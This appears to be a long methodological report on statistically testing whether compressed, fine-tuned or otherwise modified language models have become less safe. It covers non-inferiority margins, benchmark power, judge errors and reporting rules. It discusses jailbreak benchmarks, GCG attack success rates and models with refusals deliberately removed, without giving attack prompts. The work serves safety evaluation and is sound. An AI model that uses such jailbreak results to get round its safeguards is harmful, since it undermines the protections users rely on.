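or about 1,200 per model here. Halving the margin multiplies this by four. A modification that must pass in all ten categories needs more, because it has ten chances to fail. With 2,000 prompts per category, a harmless modification passes each test 94% of the time but all ten only about half the time. A 90% chance of passing all ten takes about 3,100 prompts per category. The tester doesn't need to correct for ten tests, though, because a modification that is too harmful in any category still has at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

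Published claims about compressed models rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that compression had left a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. None stated a margin in advance, and five reported too little to assess numerically. In one of Singh's experiments, two 4-bit versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, although 17.7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Singh's formula uses this churn in place of 2p₀(1 − p₀) and gives 2,730 questions for a margin of 2 points. That is correct for a non-inferiority test with 80% power. But an equivalence test must rule out a 2-point difference in both directions, so two equal models would pass only about 60% of the time with 2,730 questions, and reaching 80% would take about 3,800.

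Poor measurement also has worse consequences in a non-inferiority test than in a test for a difference. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial unable to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are. If a judge catches only 40% of harmful responses and never mislabels a harmless one, a true rise from 1% to 3% looks like a rise from 0.4% to 1.2%, and with enough prompts the modification will pass a 1-point margin. Mixing up the two groups has the same effect, for example if a routing fault sends some of the modified model's prompts to the original. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants in a drug trial switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

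The agency considers a trial that also includes a placebo the ideal design, because the placebo comparison shows whether the trial could have detected a difference. The positive controls described earlier do the same in a model test.

### Choosing a margin

The same data can pass a test with one margin and fail it with a narrower one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether a version of GPT-4.1 had changed its treatment of people from different groups over a year. Five of nine comparisons passed with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, and none passed with a margin of 0.10.

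Passing a margin chosen after the results are known is therefore weak evidence that nothing worsened. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 percentage points once the main results were in. All five comparisons passed, but the paper states that nobody had fixed this margin in advance or shown that a 7-point difference was negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that its data would pass, which lets readers apply their own standard. For *SafeStart*'s four-expert version, that margin would be 2.54 points, the upper limit of the interval. Someone would still have to decide whether a rise of that size is acceptable.

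The European Medicines Agency says that a safety margin should be based on an acceptable increase in risk. A tester can set the margin for a model by first deciding how many extra harmful responses would be tolerable. If users make 10,000 requests of some kind each month, a 1-percentage-point margin allows 100 more harmful responses. That may be acceptable for mild insults but is very unlikely to be acceptable for encouragement of suicide.

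For the most severe harms, this reasoning leads to margins that are almost impossible to test. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests a year for help with nerve agents, and its developer will tolerate one extra harmful response in ten years. The margin is then one in 10,000. If the original's rate is also one in 10,000, the test needs about 124,000 prompts per model for this one harm, even assuming the test prompts resemble what attackers will send. In drug trials, the agency calls it bad practice to choose a larger margin because it is more feasible to test, and says researchers should acknowledge that they cannot show what they set out to show. A developer that cannot run a large enough test would have to rely on other protections, such as filters or restricted access, and should not describe a smaller test as evidence that the risk is unchanged.

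The agency also rejects wider margins based on benefits that a drug is only assumed to have. By the same reasoning, the expected savings from a compressed model do not justify a wider safety margin. After the test, the developer can weigh the measured savings against the measured risk.

### Who should have to prove what

A test for a difference puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm, which gives developers an incentive to test less. In the invented example, cutting the test from 500 prompts to 100 would raise the share of true regressions missed from about 27% to more than 70%. A non-inferiority test reverses this incentive, because even a harmless modification will usually fail a small test. The case for it is strongest when the harm would be catastrophic and little would be lost by rejecting a harmless modification.

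The same argument has arisen in European pesticide regulation. Honeybee field studies have consistently been too small to reach the statistical power that official guidance requires, which may have let harmful products onto the market. The European Food Safety Authority therefore advised regulators to treat a pesticide as low-risk only if a study can reject the hypothesis that it shrinks colonies by more than an agreed limit, and it recommends a limit of 10%. Critics replied that this would require too many field sites.

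The amount of testing required is a serious objection for models too. At 3,100 prompts for each of ten categories, 200 modifications would need 6.2 million responses, compared with 1.25 million for the first two-stage design above. Many modifications are personal experiments that nobody will deploy widely. A reasonable compromise is to screen all modifications in two stages and require non-inferiority tests only for those about to reach many users and for the most severe harms where such a test is feasible.

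The question already has some regulatory importance. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers may need to publish summaries of their safety work, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says a model can be exempt if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once, demonstrates the safety of the largest and applies similar safeguards to another. Similar safeguards are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of harmful response rates. In Kaya's quantization study, a 4-bit copy had the same safety training as its original but still gave significantly more harmful replies under a forced start.

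### How small changes add up

A modified model can pass a non-inferiority margin and still be worse than the original. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected 174 non-inferiority trials and simulated each one many times, assuming that 69% of new treatments were somewhat worse than the old ones. On average, 52% of the treatments that passed were worse. The result depends on the assumed 69%, but it shows that a wide margin gives little protection. The median margin in trials with a yes-or-no outcome was 10 percentage points.

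Small rises in the harmful response rate accumulate when developers stack changes, for instance by fine-tuning a model, merging it with another, quantizing the result and adding a system prompt. They do not accumulate across 200 modifications that each start from the same original. In a stack, each step can pass a 1-point margin if developers test it only against the step before, as with the successive builds described earlier. Suppose the rate starts at 1%, each change raises it by 0.3 points, and developers test each model on 2,000 prompts. The first change passes about two times in three. The tenth, which starts from a higher and therefore noisier rate, still passes about one time in three. A developer with hundreds of candidates could easily find ten that pass, and together they would raise the rate to 4%.

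*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* simulated this for a diagnostic program with a 5-point margin. The proposed updates alternately lowered sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) by 2.5 points, each time raising the other by half as much. A policy that compared each update with the latest approved version accepted about nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, while specificity fell by almost as much. A policy that compared every update with the initial version accepted about one, and sensitivity ended at 77.9%.

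*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, similarly argues that margins should depend at least partly on the comparison drug's placebo-controlled trials, not only on its result in a later comparison with another drug. For models, this means setting one total allowance relative to the original model and testing the complete stack against that allowance. This test also catches harmful combinations of changes that each passed alone. For example, a quantization method may be harmless for the original model but harmful for a fine-tuned version.

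Comparing updates only with the original version, however, does not protect later improvements. In another of the medical simulations, updates first improved the program and then alternated between making it worse and better. The policy that compared updates only with the original accepted many of the bad ones and ended with a sensitivity of 74.9%. A policy that required each update to be acceptable relative to every previously approved version, and limited the expected number of bad approvals, ended at 79.9%. This policy can't maintain that limit indefinitely without also blocking many good updates, so the paper suggests a full expert review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling the updates in between.

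## How jailbreak benchmark results are reported now

Most published safety tests report attack success rates in a table with one row per model. To tell whether one model is really worse than another, a reader also needs to know how many prompts the models answered, how often the judge was wrong and how many comparisons the researchers made. More researchers have published this information since 2025, but readers often still have to reconstruct it from the percentages.

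### What the main benchmarks can detect

The best-known jailbreak benchmarks contain between 100 and a few hundred harmful requests, while MLCommons' AILuminate has 12,000 hidden prompts in its general safety test. The table uses the earlier formulas to give the smallest rise in the harmful response rate that each benchmark can detect with 80% power in a single one-sided 5% test. The last column assumes a paired comparison in which 10% of labels change.

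| Benchmark | Prompts | Smallest rise from 1% (points) | Smallest rise from 20% (points) | Smallest rise from 20%, paired (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 7.6 |
| HarmBench, standard test requests | 159 | 5.1 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 3.1 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| AILuminate, one hazard category | 1,000 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
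| AILuminate, all categories | 12,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The figures for a rise from 1% are somewhat optimistic, because they rely on the normal approximation. Even by these figures, JailbreakBench would miss a rise from 1% to 5% about half the time. Results for single categories are weaker still, since SORRY-Bench has only ten requests in each of its 44 categories. If a model gives no harmful response to those ten, its true rate in that category could still be as high as 26%.

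A larger benchmark gives more precise scores. *Safety Game* (2025), which presents a method for choosing the safest of several candidate answers, includes a power analysis and McNemar's tests. It relies on SafetyBench partly because that benchmark is large, with 11,435 multiple-choice questions. The 95% interval for a SafetyBench score extends at most 0.9 percentage points either side, compared with up to 6.6 points for another of the paper's benchmarks, which has 221 questions.

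But a precise benchmark score can still miss a loss of safety. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested a copy of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the original. Human reviewers judged 7.4% of the original's answers to open-ended questions unsafe, compared with 37.0% of the altered copy's. SafetyBench tests whether a model can recognize safe behaviour, which the altered copy could still do.

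### How much the test set-up matters

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, gave an early account of how small datasets and inconsistent methods make jailbreak results hard to compare. In their example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, so the 95% interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. If a second model has the same result, the interval for the difference between the two models is about ±11 percentage points. They found that few researchers reported such intervals. They also found that key results in a 2024 OpenAI paper on training models to reason about safety policies would have been inconclusive at the 5% level if based only on public datasets.

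Many researchers use only part of a benchmark, often to save money. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with as few as 40 prompts. With its default settings, the GCG attack described earlier runs the target model 256,000 times for each prompt. When a team chooses its own subset, anyone who wants a fair comparison must rerun the other methods on it. Beyer and colleagues recommend using full datasets or, where that is too expensive, small subsets that a benchmark's creators define in advance.

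They also measured how much the result depends on details that papers often leave out. They ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B several times with minor changes to the set-up that another researcher might reasonably have made. The attack success rate varied from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one.

One comparison in these runs shows how the effect of a change in the test can be mistaken for the effect of a modification. Beyer and colleagues describe the 8-bit copy's success rate of 71% as 14% lower than the 85% measured with a common default set-up. But the two runs also used different chat templates, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. With the 8-bit copy's template, the 16-bit model scored 77%, so the like-for-like difference is 6 points. Without pairing, a tester would need about 660 prompts to detect a difference of that size.

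### What has changed since 2025

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles published between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered AI benchmarks in general, and there appears to be no similar count for safety papers or for papers published since 2024.

Some researchers now have to complete a checklist that asks whether their paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of the advice that models give on privacy and security, answers yes because it reports p-values for all comparisons and the spread of responses to each question. A paper can satisfy this checklist question without stating how small a difference it could have detected or how many comparisons it made.

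*ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks spread over several messages, repeats its main table of results with a 95% interval for every figure. The safety tests use 3,738 dialogues from five collections. *ShallowDefend* warns that the evidence is stronger for some comparisons than for others. The clearest result is for one version of the defence on Qwen3-8B, where the intervals for that version and the strongest competing method do not overlap in any of the five collections.

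Two 95% intervals of equal width are completely separate only when the difference is significant at about the 0.6% level, which is a demanding standard. So overlapping intervals do not show that two methods are equally safe. A reader needs an interval for the difference itself, which will usually be narrower if both models answered the same prompts.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made such paired comparisons in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off. In thinking mode, the model reasons in writing before it answers.

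| Qwen3 size (billions of parameters) | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Rise on prompts answered in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% | 6.2 points |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% | 9.2 points |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% | 3.2 points |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1.7 points |

The last column leaves out prompts for which either mode produced no final answer, since a missing answer is not a refusal. The rise was significant for the three smaller models but not for the largest. The abstract reports an increase "in all cases", which is true of the observed rates but not established for every model. A rise in all four models is some evidence of a general effect, though it would happen by chance one time in 16.

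Latif and colleagues also compared 12 versions of another model, OLMo 3, saved at different stages of training. In one series, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.0% after an early stage and 3.9% at the end, a difference of about four answers across 440 prompts. On AILuminate, the same two versions had unsafe rates of 4.8% and 9.8%, which is much better evidence that the later training made the model less safe.

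### Small declines between model releases

Developers of the largest models publish safety rates in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Claude Fable 5.1's harmless rate on disordered eating, cited in the first section, was 95.7%. Detecting a one-point fall from that rate in the next release would take about 5,600 prompts per model, or fewer with pairing.

Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. If a new model were exactly as safe as its predecessor and the developer applied a one-sided 5% test to each combination, five or six would appear significantly worse by chance. A single small decline in such a table therefore means little. A claim that the new model is "similar" to the old one also means little unless the developer states an equivalence margin.

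### Four studies of many modifications

Studies that test many modifications at once need these details most. Four such studies differ widely in what they report.

The first version of the quantization study by Kharinaev and colleagues, which is the source of the figures below, covers ten quantized copies of two models. A later version covers 66 copies of four models. Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and quantization format in the June 2026 study described earlier. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used their SafeTune software to compare 16 fine-tuned models with the originals in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. *SafeStart* measures what happens to nine models when a server runs fewer of their experts to save time.

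| What the study reports | Kharinaev and colleagues | Kadadekar | Seth and colleagues | *SafeStart* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals for changes in safety | No | No | No | Yes |
| Number of labels that changed each way | No | No | No | Yes |
| Null modification | None | None named, though the 8-bit copies come close | None | Repeated runs of the original |
| Family of tests | No significance tests on safety rates | Fixed thresholds applied to all 51 rows | No significance tests on safety rates | 21 main tests with Holm's correction |
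| Check on the judge | Human labels for four versions of one model | A second model | Each benchmark's usual judge | A second model and human labels |

A result reported without confidence intervals can still be right, and readers can sometimes calculate the intervals themselves. Kharinaev and colleagues report the share of safe answers to 1,067 questions. In a rough unpaired test on those shares, eight of the ten quantized copies were significantly less safe than their originals, even with Bonferroni's correction for ten tests. The evidence on the other two is weak. The share of safe answers fell by 1.7 percentage points for one copy of Mistral 7B (p-value about 0.14), and one copy of Llama gave two more safe answers than its original.

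Their comparison between benchmarks is less reliable. They created the 1,067 questions because they thought an existing set, XSafety, was too easy. A 4-bit copy of Llama made with AWQ lost 0.57 points on XSafety and 3.56 on the new questions, which they present as a 523% increase. But the loss on XSafety was only 16 answers out of 2,800 and could easily be due to chance. If the true loss was close to zero, the percentage increase could be almost any size.

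Kadadekar gives intervals for some quantities, including the agreement between two judges, but not for the falls in refusal rate. The nine worrying falls, which range from 12 to 68 points, are all whole multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each version answered 220 prompts. If so, and if the two sets of labels were independent, any fall of about 14.6 points or more would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 45 modified versions. Six of the nine falls are larger than that. The other three, of 12.3, 12.3 and 13.6 points, might also remain significant in an analysis of the paired data, but the published figures are not enough to check this.

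The SafeTune paper draws one conclusion from a sample that was probably much too small. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, then tested it on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending advice. They describe a collapse in refusals, from 8.3% to zero. All the percentages for these prompts are multiples of 1/24, so refusals probably fell from two out of 24 to none. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.24. The same prompts provide better evidence of a different problem, which is that the share of answers using a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. If there were 24 prompts, that is a rise from 16 to 23, with a p-value of 0.011.

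### What repeated runs add

*SafeStart* is the only one of the four that shows how much its results vary when the model stays the same. It reran each of seven original models four times with the prompts in a different order. The models always chose the most probable next word, but their responses can still vary because graphics processors that handle many requests together do not produce exactly the same numbers every time. In one rerun of a DeepSeek model, 17 of 472 labels changed from harmless to harmful and 19 changed the other way. Across 84 such comparisons, the attack success rate never shifted by more than 2.75 points.

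When the server ran three experts instead of four on Qwen1.5-MoE, the success rate of a jailbreak that forbids the model to refuse rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. The change turned 101 harmless responses harmful, and the net rise implies that about 14 harmful ones became harmless. In a rerun of the original four-expert setup, 9 labels changed to harmful and 11 to harmless.

The 8-bit copies of four models in Kadadekar's study are close to null modifications, although the study does not use them that way. Their refusal rates, as labelled by the judge, changed by at most 2.6 percentage points, so noise alone is unlikely to have produced the falls of 20 points or more in other versions.

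Seth and colleagues trained each of their 16 fine-tuned models once, with one random seed. Fifteen of them refused less than their originals on average across seven benchmarks. Refusal fell by 15.7 to 64.5 points in 11 models and by 0.3 to 5.6 points in the other four, three of which were trained on mathematics. In the study by Cao and colleagues, runs that differed only in their seed varied by a median of 5 points, so the four small falls could disappear or reverse if someone repeated the training. The 15 results are also not independent, because the fine-tuned versions of each model share one measurement of the original. It would be better supported to say that refusal fell substantially in 11 of the 16 models.

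### Which comparisons the researchers made

Listing every version tested, including those that showed no change, guards against selective reporting. All four studies do this for their main results, but only *SafeStart* also separates planned tests from exploratory ones. Its 21 planned tests cover seven models and three ways of presenting each request. Three models became significantly less safe under the jailbreak that forbids refusal. *SafeStart* acknowledges that its researchers chose this set of planned tests and the 3-point equivalence margin only after running the first two models.

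*SafeStart* then proposes a repair that runs all the experts at the start of each response. The researchers tested it on 889 new requests, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. Two of the three repaired models passed the test of being no more than 3 points worse than their originals, and the third did not. This is much stronger evidence than another test on the original 472 prompts, which the researchers had used while developing the repair.

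A complete table can still mislead if it is presented without a calculation of what chance would produce. Kadadekar reports that all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure were positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. This does not show that the relationship truly reverses between models. If quality and safety were unrelated in all six models, each model would be about equally likely to show either sign, and a given pairing would show both signs 97% of the time. The 36 pairings also overlap heavily, since they reuse the same models and closely related measures. The result does support Kadadekar's advice against relying on quality scores, but the large falls in refusal are better evidence for that advice.

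Stating the family is also not enough if every test looks only for improvement, as in the sycophancy study by Mytsyk and colleagues.

### How the studies checked their judges

Kharinaev and colleagues used a model as judge and found that it agreed with human labels 92% of the time. That figure is less impressive when most answers are safe. People labelled 90.6% of the original Llama's answers safe, so a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with them 90.6% of the time on that model and about 80% of the time across the four versions that people labelled.

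The human labels also show why a report needs to define what it counts. In a 2-bit copy of Llama, the share of safe answers fell by 11.8 percentage points, but the share of unsafe answers rose by only 6.1. Most of the remaining difference came from gibberish and repeated text, which the reviewers put in a separate category. Counting every answer not labeled safe as unsafe would nearly double the apparent regression.

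In Kadadekar's study, a second judge model relabelled 11,470 responses and gave the same label as the first 89.9% of the time. Switching judges did not change any of the conclusions about the most worrying versions. The results are therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of one judge, but two models can make the same mistakes, and no people checked their labels.

SafeTune scores each of its seven benchmarks with that benchmark's usual judge. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on medical data, refused 79.5% of requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. This gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The prompts and the judge may both have contributed, but the two scores alone do not show how much each did. A tester could separate the two causes by having one judge label the responses from both benchmarks. Seth and colleagues average all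 seven benchmarks to depend less on any one, but they also say that the benchmarks measure different things and need to be reported separately.

*SafeStart* has the most thorough check, in which two people labelled 587 responses without knowing which version had produced each one, and agreed on 97.3% of them. The table gives the change in harmful responses under the jailbreak for the two models whose responses they labelled.

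| Who labelled the responses | Qwen1.5-MoE (points) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | +18.4 | +6.6 |
| Second judge | +16.5 | +5.3 |
| People, counting only clearly harmful responses | +13.6 | +2.5 |
| People, also counting partial compliance | +17.0 | +4.7 |

For Qwen1.5-MoE, all four figures support a large regression. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rise of 2.5 points in clearly harmful responses was not significant (p = 0.088), but the rise under the broader definition was. The main judge's result had remained significant after Holm's correction, but that correction does not address what counts as harmful. For a third model, Ling-lite, one of the two automated judges showed a rise of 0.8 points and the other a fall of 4.7.

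### Drug safety's reporting rules

Drug researchers have had similar problems with disproportionality studies. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites one review in which more than 75% of published analyses left out information that readers needed to understand or repeat them, such as the threshold for a flag and the comparison group of drugs. Another review found that more than 66% overstated their results, for instance by claiming that a drug caused an event or by estimating its risk from reports alone.

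In 2024 an international group published the READUS-PV reporting guideline. Thirty-four experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on 14 items for the article and four for its abstract. Under the guideline, researchers should explain why they did the analysis, define the cases and the comparison group, justify how they cleaned the data, and say whether anyone read the individual reports. They should also present all results and discuss how they tried to reduce bias. The guideline distinguishes a statistical flag from a safety signal, which requires a plausible case that the drug may be responsible.

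READUS-PV covers how to report an analysis but not how to carry it out. Fusaroli and colleagues list several unsolved problems with the studies themselves, including missing power calculations, a lack of prespecified analysis plans and false positives from multiple comparisons. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 commentary, calls the guideline's value in reducing false positives speculative because nobody has yet tested it on real studies.

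Some researchers publish their completed READUS-PV checklists. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a 2026 study of 18.3 million reports, includes them along with its analysis code. Merely citing the guideline is weaker evidence of good practice. For example, Wang, Xie and Ma (2026) say in *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* that they followed it, but they get its full name wrong.

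Wang and colleagues' study of four multiple sclerosis drugs also uses a common substitute for multiple-comparison correction. It flags a drug-event pair only if four methods agree: the reporting odds ratio, the proportional reporting ratio, the information component and the empirical Bayes score. Wang and colleagues argue that this requirement already protects against false positives from testing many pairs, so they apply no further correction. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, another 2026 study, uses the same rule.

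All four methods use the same four counts, so they are not independent. Suppose that a large database contains 10,000 unrelated pairs, each with one expected report. About 190 of them will have four or more reports by chance. Under the formulas and thresholds that Wang and colleagues print, three of the methods flag exactly those 190 pairs. The fourth requires five reports, which about 37 pairs reach, so requiring all four methods to agree is no stricter than using the fourth alone. The rule removes many false flags, but it gives no estimate of what share of the remaining flags are false.

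The fourth method should shrink ratios based on few reports, but the formula printed in the study is the plain ratio of observed to expected reports. For ponesimod, which had only five reports of arrhythmia, the study gives a ratio of 6.3 with a lower limit of 5.4, but by its own formula the lower limit would be about 2.6.

Model testers could make a similar mistake with judges. If four judges agree about the same 220 responses, the labels are probably more reliable, but the sample is still only 220 responses. Only more prompts or a retest can reduce the chance that the modified model happened to do badly on those prompts.

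### What a report should state

To let a reader judge a claimed regression, a report should state:

1. **The models and settings.** This means the exact versions of the original and the modification, their system prompts and chat templates, how they sampled words, the length limit and the number of attempts per prompt.
2. **The prompts.** The report should say where they came from, how many there were in each harm category, and how the tester chose them if they are part of a larger set.
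3. **The definition of harm and the judge's errors.** People should check the judge on both models, and the report should give the share of harmful responses it missed and the share of harmless ones it mislabelled.
4. **The counts.** These include the number of harmful responses from each model, the number of labels that changed in each direction, and an interval for the difference.
5. **The result when nothing changed.** A rerun of the original or another null modification provides this. For fine-tuning, the report should also say how much the result varied between random seeds.
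6. **Every comparison made.** The report should list all the modifications and categories tested, say which tests the tester planned in advance, and give the correction and the rule for raising a flag.
7. **What the test could have missed.** For a finding of no significant change, this is the smallest rise the test could reliably detect. For a claim that the modification is no worse, it is the equivalence margin, when the tester set it and why.
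8. **The retest.** The report should say whether the rise appeared again on new prompts, and give the size of the rise measured there.
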